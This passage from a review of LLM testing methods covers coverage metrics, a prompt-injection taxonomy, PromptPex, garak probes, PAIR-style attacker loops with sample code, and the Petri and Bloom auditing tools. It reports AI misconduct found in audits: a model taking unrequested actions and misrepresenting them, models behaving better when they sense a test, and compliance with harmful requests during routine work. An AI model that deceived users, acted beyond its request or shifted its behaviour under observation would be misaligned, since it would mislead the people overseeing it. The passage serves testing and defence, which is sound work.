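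Even compression distance found failures more slowly than random order on 17 of the 46 tasks. Yoon and colleagues suggest that the best distance depends on whether a task is about the input's form or its meaning. A string of brackets, for example, has little meaning for an embedding model to represent. They have no method yet for predicting which distance will suit a new task, so a tester could choose one that performs worse than random order.

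A variant of the method measures distances only from inputs that passed, so it can choose inputs similar to known failures. This improved results with compression distance on 32 tasks, but the average gain was under 1%. Yoon and colleagues argue that several similar failures can help a developer recognise a pattern and correct the template. A tester looking for many different defects might prefer the original version.

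The study also casts doubt on whether diverse outputs indicate a good test suite. Inputs chosen with Sentence-BERT produced answers with 4.8% more distinct words than randomly chosen inputs, a statistically significant increase, but did not reveal failures significantly sooner.

### Taxonomies and pairs of categories

A taxonomy lists the ways in which tests can differ and the categories for each. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, developed one for prompt injection, an attack in which instructions hidden in a web page, email or other material divert an AI agent from its user's task. It has nine dimensions with two categories each:

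| Dimension | Usual category | Rarer category |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the instruction | untrusted | trusted |
| Number of parts | one | several |
| Visibility to the user | visible | hidden |
| Form | readable as it stands | needs decoding or translation |
| Condition for acting | none | acts only if a condition is met |
| Lasting change to the agent, such as its memory | no | yes |
| Topic | unrelated to the user's task | related to it |
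| Intended effect | changes which actions the agent takes | changes only their content |
| User's own task | disrupted | completed |

A complete description of an attack takes one of two categories from each of the nine dimensions, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations. Pairwise coverage requires only that every two categories from different dimensions occur together in at least one test. There are 36 ways to choose two dimensions, and each has four combinations of categories, which makes 144 pairs.

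This needs few tests because each test covers many pairs at once. Suppose the library's prompts can be in English or Spanish, polite or rude, and correctly spelled or misspelled. That makes eight combinations and 12 pairs, and four prompts cover all the pairs:

- English, polite, correctly spelled
- English, rude, misspelled
- Spanish, polite, misspelled
- Spanish, rude, correctly spelled

Testers call such a set a covering array. For nine dimensions with two categories each, six well-chosen tests are enough to cover all 144 pairs. Covering every pair can still leave out combinations of three, so the four library prompts would miss a defect that appears only when a prompt is Spanish, rude and misspelled. As *TestifAI* (2026) explains, testers can require every combination of three or more categories instead, but this takes more tests.

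Chang and colleagues labelled the attacks in nine prompt-injection benchmarks and found that the benchmarks together missed 19 of the 144 pairs (13.2%). Fifteen of the missing pairs join two categories from the right-hand column of the table, which is 42% of the 36 such pairs. The other four are among the 108 pairs that include at least one usual category.

Most of the benchmarks consist largely of visible, readable, one-part attacks that set no condition and leave no lasting change in the agent. Attacks that set a condition, change the agent's memory or come in several parts appear mainly in benchmarks built to study them, so they rarely occur together with other rare categories. Chang and colleagues consider these the more serious gaps, because filling them usually means redesigning the benchmark or the agent's environment. Encoded attacks are also rare, but testers can make them by encoding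 existing ones.

A large benchmark can still be narrow. LLMail-Inject contains 208,095 different attacks, but all of them belong to four scenarios, which largely determine their categories. The 13.2% figure counts a pair as covered if it occurs in any of the nine benchmarks, so a team that tests its agent on only one of them will miss more pairs.

To test whether unusual combinations matter, Chang and colleagues had a language model rewrite 40 attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark. The new versions took effect only under a certain condition, concerned the user's own topic and changed only the content of the agent's actions. None of the originals succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna without added defences, but 17.5% of the new versions did. Depending on which of four defences was added, between 2.5% and 20% of them succeeded.

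The rewritten attacks exposed failures that the originals missed, but their categories may not be the only reason. A recent model rewrote them, so they may also have worked because they were newer or better written. A fairer comparison would include 40 newly written attacks in the same categories as the originals.

Coverage of a taxonomy also depends on judgements about labels. The researchers treated booking a hotel and booking a flight as different topics, though a travel company might consider them the same. Coverage depends on the choice of dimensions too. Suppose a suite covered all 144 pairs and the testers then added a tenth dimension, for whether the attack is in text or in an image. If every existing attack used text, the suite would still cover 162 of the new total of 180, or 90%, without having tested any images.

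### Coverage and failures in suites of equal size

Few studies directly test whether prompt suites with higher embedding or category coverage find more failures than other suites of the same size. The closest evidence comes from experiments that give each method of choosing tests the same budget.

The clearest result on pairwise coverage comes from Wan and Wang (2026), in *M³-Test*, who tested models that answer questions about pictures. They combined five kinds of change to the picture, such as blurring, with five kinds of change to the question, such as typing errors. Each change had four strengths, which made 400 combinations. For the model Qwen2.5-VL, they found 540 questions that it answered correctly in their original form and after every single change. Of these, 155 failed under at least one combination. The table shows how many of the 155 a tester would identify by running only 25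 combinations per question:

| How the tester chooses the combinations | Share of the 155 questions identified |
|---|---|
| At random | 43% |
| Covering every pair | 53% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% |
| Those that most often caused failures in other models | 80% |

Covering every pair was better than choosing at random but worse than starting with the strongest changes. Wan and Wang averaged the pairwise result over 64 covering arrays, which individually identified between 41% and 61% of the questions. All 64 had the same size and complete pairwise coverage, so a tester could not have used the coverage score to pick the best one.

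Asgari and colleagues compared methods on ten benchmarks for AI agents, using published results from 12 to 101 agents per benchmark. Each method chose 20% of the tasks without using any agent's results. The table gives the number of benchmarks on which each method found more or fewer failures than random choice, based on the median agent. The last column gives the number of failures among the 100 tasks chosen from SWE-bench Verified, where random choice found 27.4.

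| Method | More | Fewer | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farthest from earlier tasks, by embedding | 5 | 4 | 27.4 |
| Farthest from earlier tasks, by words used | 1 | 9 | 22.7 |
| Each category in turn | 6 | 2 | 29.0 |
| Each cluster in turn | 9 | 1 | 40.7 |
| Longest description first | 8 | 2 | 34.0 |
| Hardest first, as rated by a language model | 10 | 0 | 53.0 |

Adaptive random testing with embeddings was no better than random choice here, and choosing tasks with unusual wording was usually worse. Taking tasks from each cluster in turn did much better, but within each cluster that method favoured tasks with varied wording and error reports. The category method took the longest tasks in each category first. Since length alone beat random choice on eight benchmarks, some or all of these gains may come from choosing harder tasks. Choosing at random within each cluster would show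 how much the clusters contribute.

Spreading tests across categories was more useful for estimating how often an agent succeeds. On SWE-bench Verified, the category method's estimate was off by 1.8 percentage points for the median agent, compared with 3.3 for random choice and 25.8 for choosing the hardest tasks. But on USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, it did worse than random choice, with an error of 13.8 points against 4.2. Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, found a similar division in models that classify code. Measures of a model's uncertainty were good at finding failures early, while measures based on its internal representations gave more reliable estimates of accuracy.

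Tests of chat assistants also show mixed results for category grids. In the STELLAR study, ASTRAL, a tool that works through a grid of topics and styles, found more unsafe answers than both random and combinatorial testing on only two of six models. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) later compared combinatorial and random testing on navigation and car-control assistants, giving each method equal time. On one car-control assistant, combinatorial testing found 46, 61 and 66 failures with three models, while random testing found 16, 19 and 40. On a second car-control assistant and both navigation assistants, neither method was consistently better.

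These comparisons count failures rather than distinct defects, so they would favour a suite of hard tasks that finds 50 failures with the same cause over a varied suite that finds 30 failures with different causes.

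## Coverage of the requirements written in a prompt

A prompt often states what the result must be like, so testers can take their list of things to test from the prompt rather than choose the categories themselves, which they must do with a grid or taxonomy. Prompt Coverage Adequacy and PromptPex both use these requirements. When a language model writes a program from a prompt, Prompt Coverage Adequacy measures how much of the prompt the program's tests check. PromptPex is for prompts that are reused with different inputs, like the library assistant's four rules, and it generates inputs that might lead a model to break the prompt's requirements.

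### Matching tests to sentences in the prompt

In *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues give the example of a prompt for a booking system that creates bookings, cancels them, pays refunds and sends emails. Tests can run every line of the generated program while checking only that it creates and cancels bookings. The defects are in the program, not in the language model, so an ordinary test with an input and an expected output can expose them. A language model is needed only to write the program and calculate the coverage score, and a different model can be used for each.

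A parser first splits the prompt into requirements, R₁ to R_n, roughly one per sentence. The program then calculates how improbable each test is for a model that has read the prompt. For a test T made up of the tokens t₁ to t_m, this is the entropy

H(T | R) = −(1/m) Σ log P(t_i | t₁ … t_{i−1}, R),

where R is the full set of requirements. A low entropy means that the test is unsurprising after this prompt.

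The next step, called spotlighting, raises the model's attention to one requirement. When a transformer processes a token, it assigns an attention weight to each token it can draw on, and these weights add up to 1. If the words of requirement R_i have a combined weight ψ below 0.1, the program multiplies their weights by 0.1/ψ and then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. For example, a combined weight of 0.04 becomes 0.10/(0.10 + 0.96), or about 0.094.

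The test covers requirement R_i if spotlighting it lowers the entropy by enough:

H(T | R with R_i spotlighted) − H(T | R) < τ,

where the threshold τ is zero or negative. The reasoning is that more attention to a relevant sentence should make the test easier to predict, while more attention to an irrelevant one should distract the model. The score for a test suite is the share of requirements that at least one test covers.

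In practice, the average over tokens was unreliable for long tests. Tambon and colleagues therefore ask the model whether the test follows from the requirements, and use only the probability of the single token that means yes:

H(T | R) ≈ −log P(yes | R, T).

If spotlighting a requirement raises this probability from 0.60 to 0.75, the entropy falls from 0.51 to 0.29, a change of −0.22. Spotlighting also causes small changes unrelated to relevance, so the researchers tuned τ on a few examples.

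This shortcut uses the model as a kind of judge, but the score depends on how much the model's answer changes, not on the answer itself. If the probability of yes is 0.99, the entropy can fall by at most 0.01, so with a τ of −0.05 the test could not count as covering any requirement. If the probability rises from 0.05 to 0.08, the entropy falls by 0.47, although the model still almost certainly rejects the test. A test with a wrong expected output could therefore count as covering a requirement.

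The calculation needs white-box access to the scoring model. Tambon and colleagues used two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder with 14 billion weights and Gemma 3 with 12 billion. The program under test can come from any model.

### A test that adds no code coverage

One of the problems in HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python tasks, asks for a function that takes two positive integers, n and m. The prompt has three requirements:

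1. Compute the average of the integers from n to m.
2. Round it to the nearest integer and convert it to binary.
3. Return −1 if n is greater than m.

Suppose a model writes a program that meets the first two requirements but never checks whether n is greater than m. Tambon and colleagues consider three tests:

| Inputs | Expected output | Output of the faulty program | Requirements covered |
|---|---|---|---|
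| 1 and 5 | 3, in binary | 3, in binary | 1 and 2 |
| 7 and 13 | 10, in binary | 10, in binary | 1 and 2 |
| 7 and 5 | −1 | 0, in binary | 3 |

The first test alone runs every statement in the program. The third test adds no statement coverage, so a tester who kept only tests that raised this score would discard the only test that exposes the defect. No statement handles the missing rule, so code coverage cannot show whether the rule was tested. Adding the third test raises prompt coverage from 2/3 to 3/3.

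The example also shows that a score of 3/3 guarantees little. The sentence about rounding contains two instructions, to round the average and to convert it to binary. The first two tests count as covering that sentence, but they check only the conversion, because their averages are exactly 3 and 10 and need no rounding. A program that dropped fractions would pass all three tests. Given 3 and 4, it would return 3, although 3.5 is usually rounded to 4.

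The prompt doesn't fully determine the expected outputs either. The average of consecutive integers is always a whole number or exactly halfway between two, so whenever it needs rounding, two integers are equally near. Python's rounding function turns 3.5 into 4 but 2.5 into 2. A tester who worked only from the prompt might reasonably expect 3 for an average of 2.5, and would then report a failure in a program that the benchmark might accept.

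### How prompt coverage relates to faults

Tambon and colleagues measured the relationship on HumanEval+, a version of the benchmark with more tests, and on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks. They had Qwen2.5-Coder write ten programs for each task, drew subsets of the benchmarks' tests, and fitted a formula for the chance p that a subset detects the fault in an incorrect program. With Qwen2.5-Coder also calculating the scores, the formula for HumanEval+ was

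log(p / (1 − p)) = −2.20 + 2.54c + 0.54s − 0.29cs,

where c is prompt coverage and s is the number of tests. For three tests on a typical task, p rises from 36% when prompt coverage is zero to 75% when it is complete, an increase of 39 percentage points. The increase was 15 points when Gemma 3 calculated the scores. On LiveCodeBench, where even suites with no prompt coverage usually detected the fault, it was 7 points with one model and 9 with the other.

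The last term of the formula makes the benefit shrink as the suite grows. On HumanEval+ with Qwen2.5-Coder, the benefit reaches zero at about nine tests (2.54/0.29), when the formula predicts that the suite already detects 93% of faults. In the other three cases, it reaches zero at between six and eleven tests. Prompt coverage therefore seems most useful when a team can run only a few tests, for instance because a person has to check each expected output.

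These results are good evidence that prompt coverage helps choose test inputs, because the tests came from the benchmarks and had reliable expected outputs. They do not show that prompt coverage predicts faults better than code coverage, which was not in the formula. Prompt coverage and code coverage also rise together. On HumanEval+, ten more points of prompt coverage, as scored by Qwen2.5-Coder, was associated with about as much extra code coverage as adding 2.5 tests to a suite of three.

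### Using the score to generate tests

Tambon and colleagues then compared the two kinds of coverage as guides for writing new tests. They chose incorrect programs that a random selection of existing tests had failed to catch, and asked GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to add more tests. For code coverage, the model received the faulty program with its uncovered lines marked; for prompt coverage, the original prompt with its uncovered requirements marked.

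A test triggers a fault if its input makes the faulty program behave differently from a correct one. To detect the fault, the test must also fail on the faulty program and pass on the correct one, which requires a suitable expected output.

| Benchmark | Guide | Faults triggered | Faults detected | Detected, as a share of triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (88 tasks) | Code coverage | 54 (61.4%) | 16 (18.2%) | 30% |
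| | Prompt coverage | 81 (92.0%) | 43 (48.9%) | 53% |
| LiveCodeBench (68 tasks) | Code coverage | 35 (51.5%) | 16 (23.5%) | 46% |
| | Prompt coverage | 52 (76.5%) | 39 (57.4%) | 75% |

Prompt coverage led to many more detected faults on both benchmarks, but the code coverage tests detected four faults on HumanEval+ and five on LiveCodeBench that the other tests missed.

Part of the gap in detected faults comes from the expected outputs rather than the choice of inputs. On HumanEval+, the tests guided by code coverage triggered 54 faults but detected only 16. If they had detected 53% of the faults they triggered, as the tests guided by prompt coverage did, they would have found about 29, which would close 47% of the gap. Starting instead from the 81 faults that the tests guided by prompt coverage triggered, the expected outputs account for 70% of the gap. The same calculations for LiveCodeBench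 give 45% and 66%.

The likely reason is that the model was shown the faulty program when it wrote tests for code coverage and took some expected outputs from it, as in the text-comparison example from Zhao and colleagues. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, found the same tendency with code from 24 Java projects. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, planted faults in 145 past changes to three large Python projects and had a model write tests for the altered code. Between 8% and 17% of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code, while only 2.4% to 4.8% failed on the faulty code and passed on the correct code. The procedure contributed to this, because the model revised each test until it passed on the code it had been shown.

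In the trial, the model wrote one set of tests from the faulty program with uncovered lines marked, and the other from the prompt with uncovered requirements marked. Because both what the model read and what was marked differed, the trial cannot show how much the prompt-coverage score contributed. A third set, written from the same prompt without marks, would separate the score's effect from the benefit of not seeing the faulty program.

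The closest evidence on this comes from Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They had five models write programs, kept the hardest faulty one for each task, and compared ways of writing tests for it. Tests that a model wrote from the task description, before any code existed, detected 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests it wrote after the faulty code. Working from the description therefore multiplied detection by about 1.8 without any coverage score, compared with 2.7 and 2.4 in the trial by Tambon and colleagues. Because the models and faults differ, we can't tell from these ratios how much of the gain came from the score, but a substantial part would probably remain without it.

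Hiding the program from the model that writes the expected outputs does not solve the oracle problem. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) studied over 6,000 faulty programs written by language models, chosen because their faults were hard to trigger. Suites that matched the highest available statement coverage triggered 32.9% of the faults, and those that did so for branch coverage triggered 38.9%, but the suites detected only 1% to 2%. When models wrote new expected outputs from the task description, without seeing the program, detection improved by only about 6.6% on average. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (Ma, 2026) tried the same approach on ten real bugs in a Java library. The expected outputs matched the written requirement more closely than they matched the program's behaviour, but their accuracy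 varied widely between bugs and between models.

### Testing the prompt as a program

*PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025) treats a prompt inside a piece of software as a program that a language model runs. Its main example is a prompt that supplies a sentence and one of its words and asks for the word's part of speech. The model must return only a tag from a list, such as JJ for an adjective, or one of two fixed replies if it cannot choose a tag. An answer that breaks one of these rules is a failure. The cause may be a weakness in the model, unclear wording in the prompt or both.

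PromptPex uses a language model for most of its work, which has five steps:

1. Describe what counts as a valid input. In the example, this is a sentence and a single word from it.
2. Extract output rules, each of which someone could check without seeing the input. One such rule is that the answer contains a tag and nothing else.
3. Write an inverse for each rule, such as that the answer contains both the tag and its full name.
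4. Generate valid inputs for every rule and every inverse rule.
5. Run these inputs on the model under test, and have a judge decide whether each answer complies with the prompt.

The inverse rules are meant to lead to inputs on which a model is more likely to break the original rule. For instance, a model might return two tags for the word "play" because it can be a noun or a verb.

The extracted rules can help developers even before they run a test. The prompt does not specify that the input must be a single word, so the developer has to decide what should happen with "ice cream". The instruction to return only the tag is also ambiguous, because it can mean the tag without its full name. This is possibly why GPT-4o sometimes added an explanation of its choice.

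PromptPex writes tests for every rule it extracts, so it covers all of a prompt's requirements if the extracted rules match the prompt. A judge model found that an average of 89% of the rules had a basis in the prompt. To look for missing rules, Sharma and colleagues built a new prompt from a description of the task and the extracted rules, then compared how often models broke the requirements with the original and new prompts. The cosine similarity between the two sets of failure rates was 96.8%, but this measure ignores the overall size of the numbers. The score would have been 100% even if the new prompt had doubled every failure rate, so this is weak evidence that the rules were complete.

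### How often PromptPex causes failures

Sharma and colleagues tested eight prompts. The tasks in seven of them were tagging words, writing in the style of Shakespeare, rewriting sentences, extracting the names of AI models, extracting labelled items from a text, sorting news articles, and turning descriptions into prompts for an image generator. The smallest model did worst on the eighth, text-to-p, where it broke the prompt's requirements in 95% of PromptPex's tests.

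The baseline was a language model given detailed instructions to write valid, varied and difficult tests from the same prompt, without extracting rules first. The trial of prompt coverage lacked this kind of comparison. The table shows the average share of tests that led to an answer breaking the prompt's requirements. The last two columns split PromptPex's tests into those that came from rules and those that came from inverse rules.

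| Model under test | Baseline | PromptPex | From rules | From inverse rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 8% | 8% | 9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11% | 13% | 4% | 21% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 16% | 28% | 24% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50% | 51% | 48% | 56% |

PromptPex's tests had a higher average failure rate than the baseline's on all four models, but the results for individual prompts were less consistent. Across the 32 combinations of prompt and model, PromptPex's failure rate was higher in 18, equal in seven and lower in seven. Much of its advantage comes from the prompt for extracting labelled items, where GPT-4o mini failed 31% of PromptPex's tests and 2% of the baseline's. Without that prompt, the baseline would have the higher average on Gemma 2, at about 11% compared with 9%.

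Inverse rules produced more failures than ordinary rules on every model, with the largest difference on Gemma 2. This supports aiming tests at ways to break a rule. But only 73% of the failing tests had inputs that a judge considered valid for the prompt, and some of the other inputs might never occur in the finished product. The judge was also sometimes wrong. For the Shakespeare prompt, it rejected ordinary requests because they were not themselves written in Shakespearean English.

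All these rates depend on GPT-4o, which wrote the tests and judged the answers, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that its errors and biases may affect the results. The judge receives only the prompt and the answer, not the input, so it checks whether an answer follows the prompt's rules, not whether it is correct. For example, a model that labelled every word as an adjective would satisfy the rule about returning only a tag.

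This would limit its use for the library assistant. A judge can tell from the answer alone whether it is under 100 words, although a word counter would be more reliable. But the judge would need to see the question to check whether the answer is in the user's language. PromptPex also does not generate the documents that some prompts receive along with a question, and it does not handle multi-turn conversations.

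A revision of the paper in February 2026 used GPT-5 to generate the tests and a different model, o4-mini, to judge the answers. It also replaced GPT-4o mini with gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI. PromptPex again caused more failures than the baseline on all four models, most clearly on gpt-oss, the most capable of them, so the result does not depend on using the same model as generator and judge. However, each test ran only once per model, at a temperature of 1, so repeating the experiment could change the failure rates for individual prompts. GitHub has added a command based on PromptPex to its tool for working with models, as its *Models CLI now auto-generates test cases and an evaluator* (2025) describes.

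### Requirements missing from the prompt

Like other forms of requirement coverage, both methods miss rules that nobody wrote down. *What Prompts Don’t Say* (2026) reports that language models could infer unstated requirements in 41.1% of cases, so a product can seem to work well even though its prompt omits an important rule. But prompts with missing requirements were twice as likely to perform worse after a change to the model or the prompt, and accuracy sometimes fell by more than 20%.

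Adding every missing requirement to the prompt does not reliably solve the problem. Models can follow only so many instructions, and some requirements conflict. A team could instead keep a separate, longer list of requirements for testing and add to the prompt only those the model fails to meet without being told.

PromptPex can help find candidates for such a list. For the prompt that sorts news articles, it produced rules with no basis in the text because the prompt did not specify whether an article could belong to several categories or whether the answer could include an explanation. These rules counted as errors in the evaluation of PromptPex's rule extraction, but they raise questions that the prompt's developer needs to answer.

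## How adversarial probes are generated

PromptPex writes all its tests before running any of them, so the model's replies do not affect which inputs it tries. Some adversarial generators work the same way, while others use each reply to choose the next input. The latter can follow up on a slightly odd answer, but they need more calls to models and their results are harder to repeat.

### Fixed libraries and templates

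The simplest generator is a template, which is a sentence with gaps and a list of words for each gap. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues introduced a well-known method of this kind, CheckList, in 2020. Testers list the abilities a model needs, such as understanding negation, and write templates for each. For a model that classifies reviews, "I didn't {like, enjoy} the {food, service, room}" gives six sentences that should all count as negative. In a trial, practitioners who used CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as those who did not and found almost three times as many bugs.

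Suppose a shop's support assistant must allow full refunds on items returned within 30 days of delivery, except sale items, which customers can only exchange. The template "My {item} arrived {number} days ago. Can I get a refund?" produces 1,200 messages from 20 full-price items and the numbers 1 to 60. A short program can work out the correct answer to each one. But all 1,200 messages have the same form and none mentions an order date, so they cannot test whether the assistant confuses that date with the delivery date.

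A probe library is a collection of ready-made attacks. garak, an open-source tool from NVIDIA, pairs each probe with detectors, which act as the oracle. The tester chooses a model and probes, garak sends the prompts, and the detectors flag replies that count as failures. Some detectors search for particular words, while others are trained classifiers. Searching for words is fast and gives the same result every time, but it can be crude. For example, a detector that counts every reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack will also count a reply that merely changes the subject.

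Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025), in *Weakest Link in the Chain*, ran 35 garak probes on six open models. The probes fell into seven categories, including role-play jailbreaks, prompt injection and requests for malware. Three of the models were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and the other three were similar models that do not. The average attack success rate was 42.5% for the reasoning models and 45.5% for the others.

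That small difference depends on the mix of probes in the library, since 17 of the 35 were role-play jailbreaks. Weighting the seven categories equally would reverse the order, with averages of 45.1% for the reasoning models and 44.4% for the others. An overall success rate from a library is therefore useful mainly for comparing versions of a model on the same probes. Even then, published prompts become less useful over time, because developers can train a model to refuse them without fixing the underlying weakness.

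### Changes that should leave the answer the same

Metamorphic testing starts from ordinary inputs and changes them in ways that should affect the answer predictably. The prediction, called a metamorphic relation, serves as the oracle. For example, the sine of x should equal the sine of 180° − x, so a tester can check a program that calculates sines without knowing any of the correct values. The paraphrased film review that Terragni describes works the same way.

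For the support assistant, a tester might start with a question about returning a lamp that arrived 12 days ago. Replacing the lamp with a kettle, changing the customer's name or adding a typing error should not change the answer. Replacing 12 days with 45 should change it from yes to no. Changes like this last one matter because an assistant that approved every refund would pass all the other tests.

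The method cannot detect an answer that is wrong in the same way every time. If the assistant always counts the 30 days from the order date, it may give the same wrong answer however the tester words the question.

Random variation causes the opposite problem, because answers can differ even when the change to the prompt had no effect. If the assistant answers yes with probability p and no otherwise, two runs of an identical prompt disagree with probability

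2p(1 − p).

For p = 0.9, this is 18%. A tester should therefore also run the original prompt several times and check whether answers to the altered prompt differ from answers to the original more often than the original's answers differ from each other.

The coverage-guided searches described earlier go a step further, since they use each result to choose which prompt to change next.

### Attacker models that read the replies

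In 2022, Perez and colleagues used one language model to write questions for another, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. A classifier then found tens of thousands of offensive replies. In the simplest version, the attacker model wrote all its questions without seeing any replies. In others, the researchers took questions that had drawn offensive replies and either showed them to the attacker as examples or trained it on them, so it learned from one batch to the next.

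In a study published the same year, Ganguli and colleagues had people write the attacks. The participants talked with several models and could change their approach after each reply. They produced almost 39,000 attacks, which the researchers released. Attacker models now hold these conversations in place of people, although the early experiments by Perez and colleagues had already shown that useful attacks do not require a conversation.

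In PAIR, a method from 2023, an attacker model writes a prompt, reads the target's reply and a judge's score, then revises the prompt and tries again. *COMET* (Xu, Li and colleagues) cites success rates of 50% to 88% for PAIR with fewer than 20 queries, on models that are now old. A related method, tree of attacks with pruning (TAP), writes several revisions at each step and continues only from the best ones.

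The following version searches for messages to which the support assistant misstates the refund rule. Each message starts a new conversation.

```
budget = 40        # number of replies the tester will pay for
history = []       # all attempts so far
confirmed = []     # messages that repeatedly cause a failure

while budget >= 6 and len(confirmed) < 3:
    message = attacker(goal, rule, history)
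    reply = assistant(message)
    score, reason = judge(rule, message, reply)   # 0 correct, 10 wrong
    history.append((message, reply, score, reason))
    budget -= 1

    if score >= 8:
        wrong = 0
        for i in range(5):                        # repeat the message
            reply = assistant(message)
            score, reason = judge(rule, message, reply)
            if score >= 8:
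                wrong += 1
        budget -= 5
        if wrong >= 3:
            confirmed.append(message)
```

The loop takes a goal, the written rule and a budget, and returns a list of messages that repeatedly cause failures. It stops after finding three such messages, or when fewer than six replies remain in the budget, because a single attempt can use up to six.

Suppose the attacker's first message asks for a refund on a sale item. The assistant correctly offers an exchange, and the judge gives a score of 0. The second message asks how long customers have to return a lamp. The assistant answers 30 days, and the judge gives a score of 3 because the assistant did not say when the 30 days begin.

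The attacker follows up on this omission. In its third message, it writes that the customer ordered a lamp on 1 March, received it on 10 March and wants to return it on 5 April. The assistant refuses because more than 30 days have passed since the order. The judge gives this reply a score of 10 because the refund period actually runs until 9 April. The program repeats the message five times, and the assistant makes the same mistake four times. After using eight of its 40 replies, the search has found that the assistant probably counts from the order date when a message gives both dates.

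The template could not have revealed this because it had no placeholder for an order date. A person could now add one and use the template to check hundreds of other dates with little extra work.

The loop can fail in several ways. The attacker may keep rewording the same idea, so that all three confirmed messages trigger failures with the same cause. It may also generate a message about something the rule does not cover, such as a sale item that arrives broken, which leaves the judge no sound basis for a verdict. And a search that continues until the judge reports a failure will also find the judge's errors. If a judge marks 2% of correct replies as failures, the chance of at least one false alarm in 40 such replies is about 55% (1 − 0.98⁴⁰). Repeating the message removes many random errors but not a consistent misreading of the rule.

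*ProofAgent Harness* (Bousetouane, 2026) uses several judges with different instructions to try to make the verdicts more reliable. The judges examine the whole conversation, link their verdicts to particular turns, and vote again when they disagree. This makes a failure easier for a person to check, though judges that run on the same model may share its errors.

Testers sometimes can't send enough queries for a long search. Xu and colleagues faced this problem in a 2025 competition in which teams attacked guarded coding models. Their program trained a smaller model to imitate the defences, tested many candidate probes on it, and sent the more promising ones to the real targets. It then used the results to choose the next strategies and retrain the smaller model. This saves queries, but the program may discard a probe that fails on the smaller model but would have worked on a real target.

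### Petri

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, takes a description of a behaviour and tests a model for it over a whole conversation. Anthropic has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI also does adversarial auditing, and its *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists this alongside fixed tests and monitoring.

The tester supplies a seed instruction, which is a short description of a scenario. One example in Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* tells an auditor model to play a user at the start of a manic episode and find out whether the target will support the user's destructive plans. The auditor writes a system prompt and a first message, and can also invent tools for the target to use. It then repeats these steps:

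1. Read the target's latest reply and any requests to use a tool.
2. Write the user's next message, or make up the result that the tool would have returned.
3. Let the target reply.

The audit ends when the auditor stops it or reaches the turn limit. A judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on qualities such as deception, flattery and general cause for concern, and explains each score. It also rates the audit itself, for example on how realistic the scenario was. The tester should check the audit ratings first, because a high score for deception means little if the auditor failed to set up the scenario.

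The auditor can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try something else, remembering the abandoned branch while the target does not. If the target firmly advises against emptying a savings account to pay for a trip, the auditor can go back and ask for help with a spontaneous holiday instead. Rolling back makes Petri good at finding failures, but it means the scores do not show how often failures occur. If each branch has an independent 5% chance of failure, an audit with nine branches has a 37% chance of at least one.

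Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) increased the number of built-in seed instructions to 181. In the main model comparison, two auditors each ran every seed on each target, producing 362 transcripts per target, and three judges scored each transcript. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both from late 2025, had the best overall results. Grok 4 deceived users more often than the other models, typically by taking an action nobody had requested and then misrepresenting it.

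Petri 3.0 followed in May 2026, when Anthropic handed the project to Meridian Labs, a non-profit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). This version separates the auditor from the target so that testers can modify either, and it adds an option called Dish, which runs the target inside a real coding product with that product's own system prompt and tools.

### When the model can tell that it is in a test

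Petri's main weakness is that its auditor has to invent the whole situation, and a model may behave better if it can tell that the situation is not real. Petri 2.0 added more realistic seed instructions and a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible actions. Together, these changes reduced how often Claude models mentioned being in a test by a median of 47.3%. But the auditor also made opportunities to misbehave less obvious, and some target models missed them, so a lower score for unrequested actions did not necessarily mean that a model was safer.

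A model can also suspect a test without mentioning it. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, therefore showed each target model pairs of transcripts, one from a Petri audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. A model that could not tell them apart would choose the audit about half the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash chose it 14% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 10%, Claude Opus 4.8 2% and GPT-5.5 1%. These figures probably overstate the problem, since a model may not notice the signs of a test unless asked to look for them.

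Ahlqvist and colleagues then had the auditor draft several versions of each action, and another copy of the target model criticised the drafts and chose the most realistic one. This raised the audit's share of wins to between 6% and 26%, depending on the model, and changed which failures the audits found. GPT-5.5 looked less concerning, because the original audits had often pushed it into drastic actions such as emailing a regulator, and the realistic ones seldom did. Sonnet 4.6 looked more concerning, because it went along with harmful requests when they were part of routine work, though it had refused when the auditor stated the harm openly.

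Another solution is to start from a real conversation. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), the auditor continues a transcript of actual use for several turns. The auditor then has much less to invent, but the test can only begin from recorded situations.

### Bloom

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, offer a tool for measuring how often a known behaviour occurs. They suggest using Petri to discover a behaviour and Bloom to find out how widespread it is. The tester describes the behaviour and can add example transcripts, and Bloom then works in four stages:

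1. A model writes a detailed account of the behaviour and how it might appear.
2. A model invents scenarios that could bring it out.
3. A model plays the user and any tools in each scenario, until the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches its maximum length.
4. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10.

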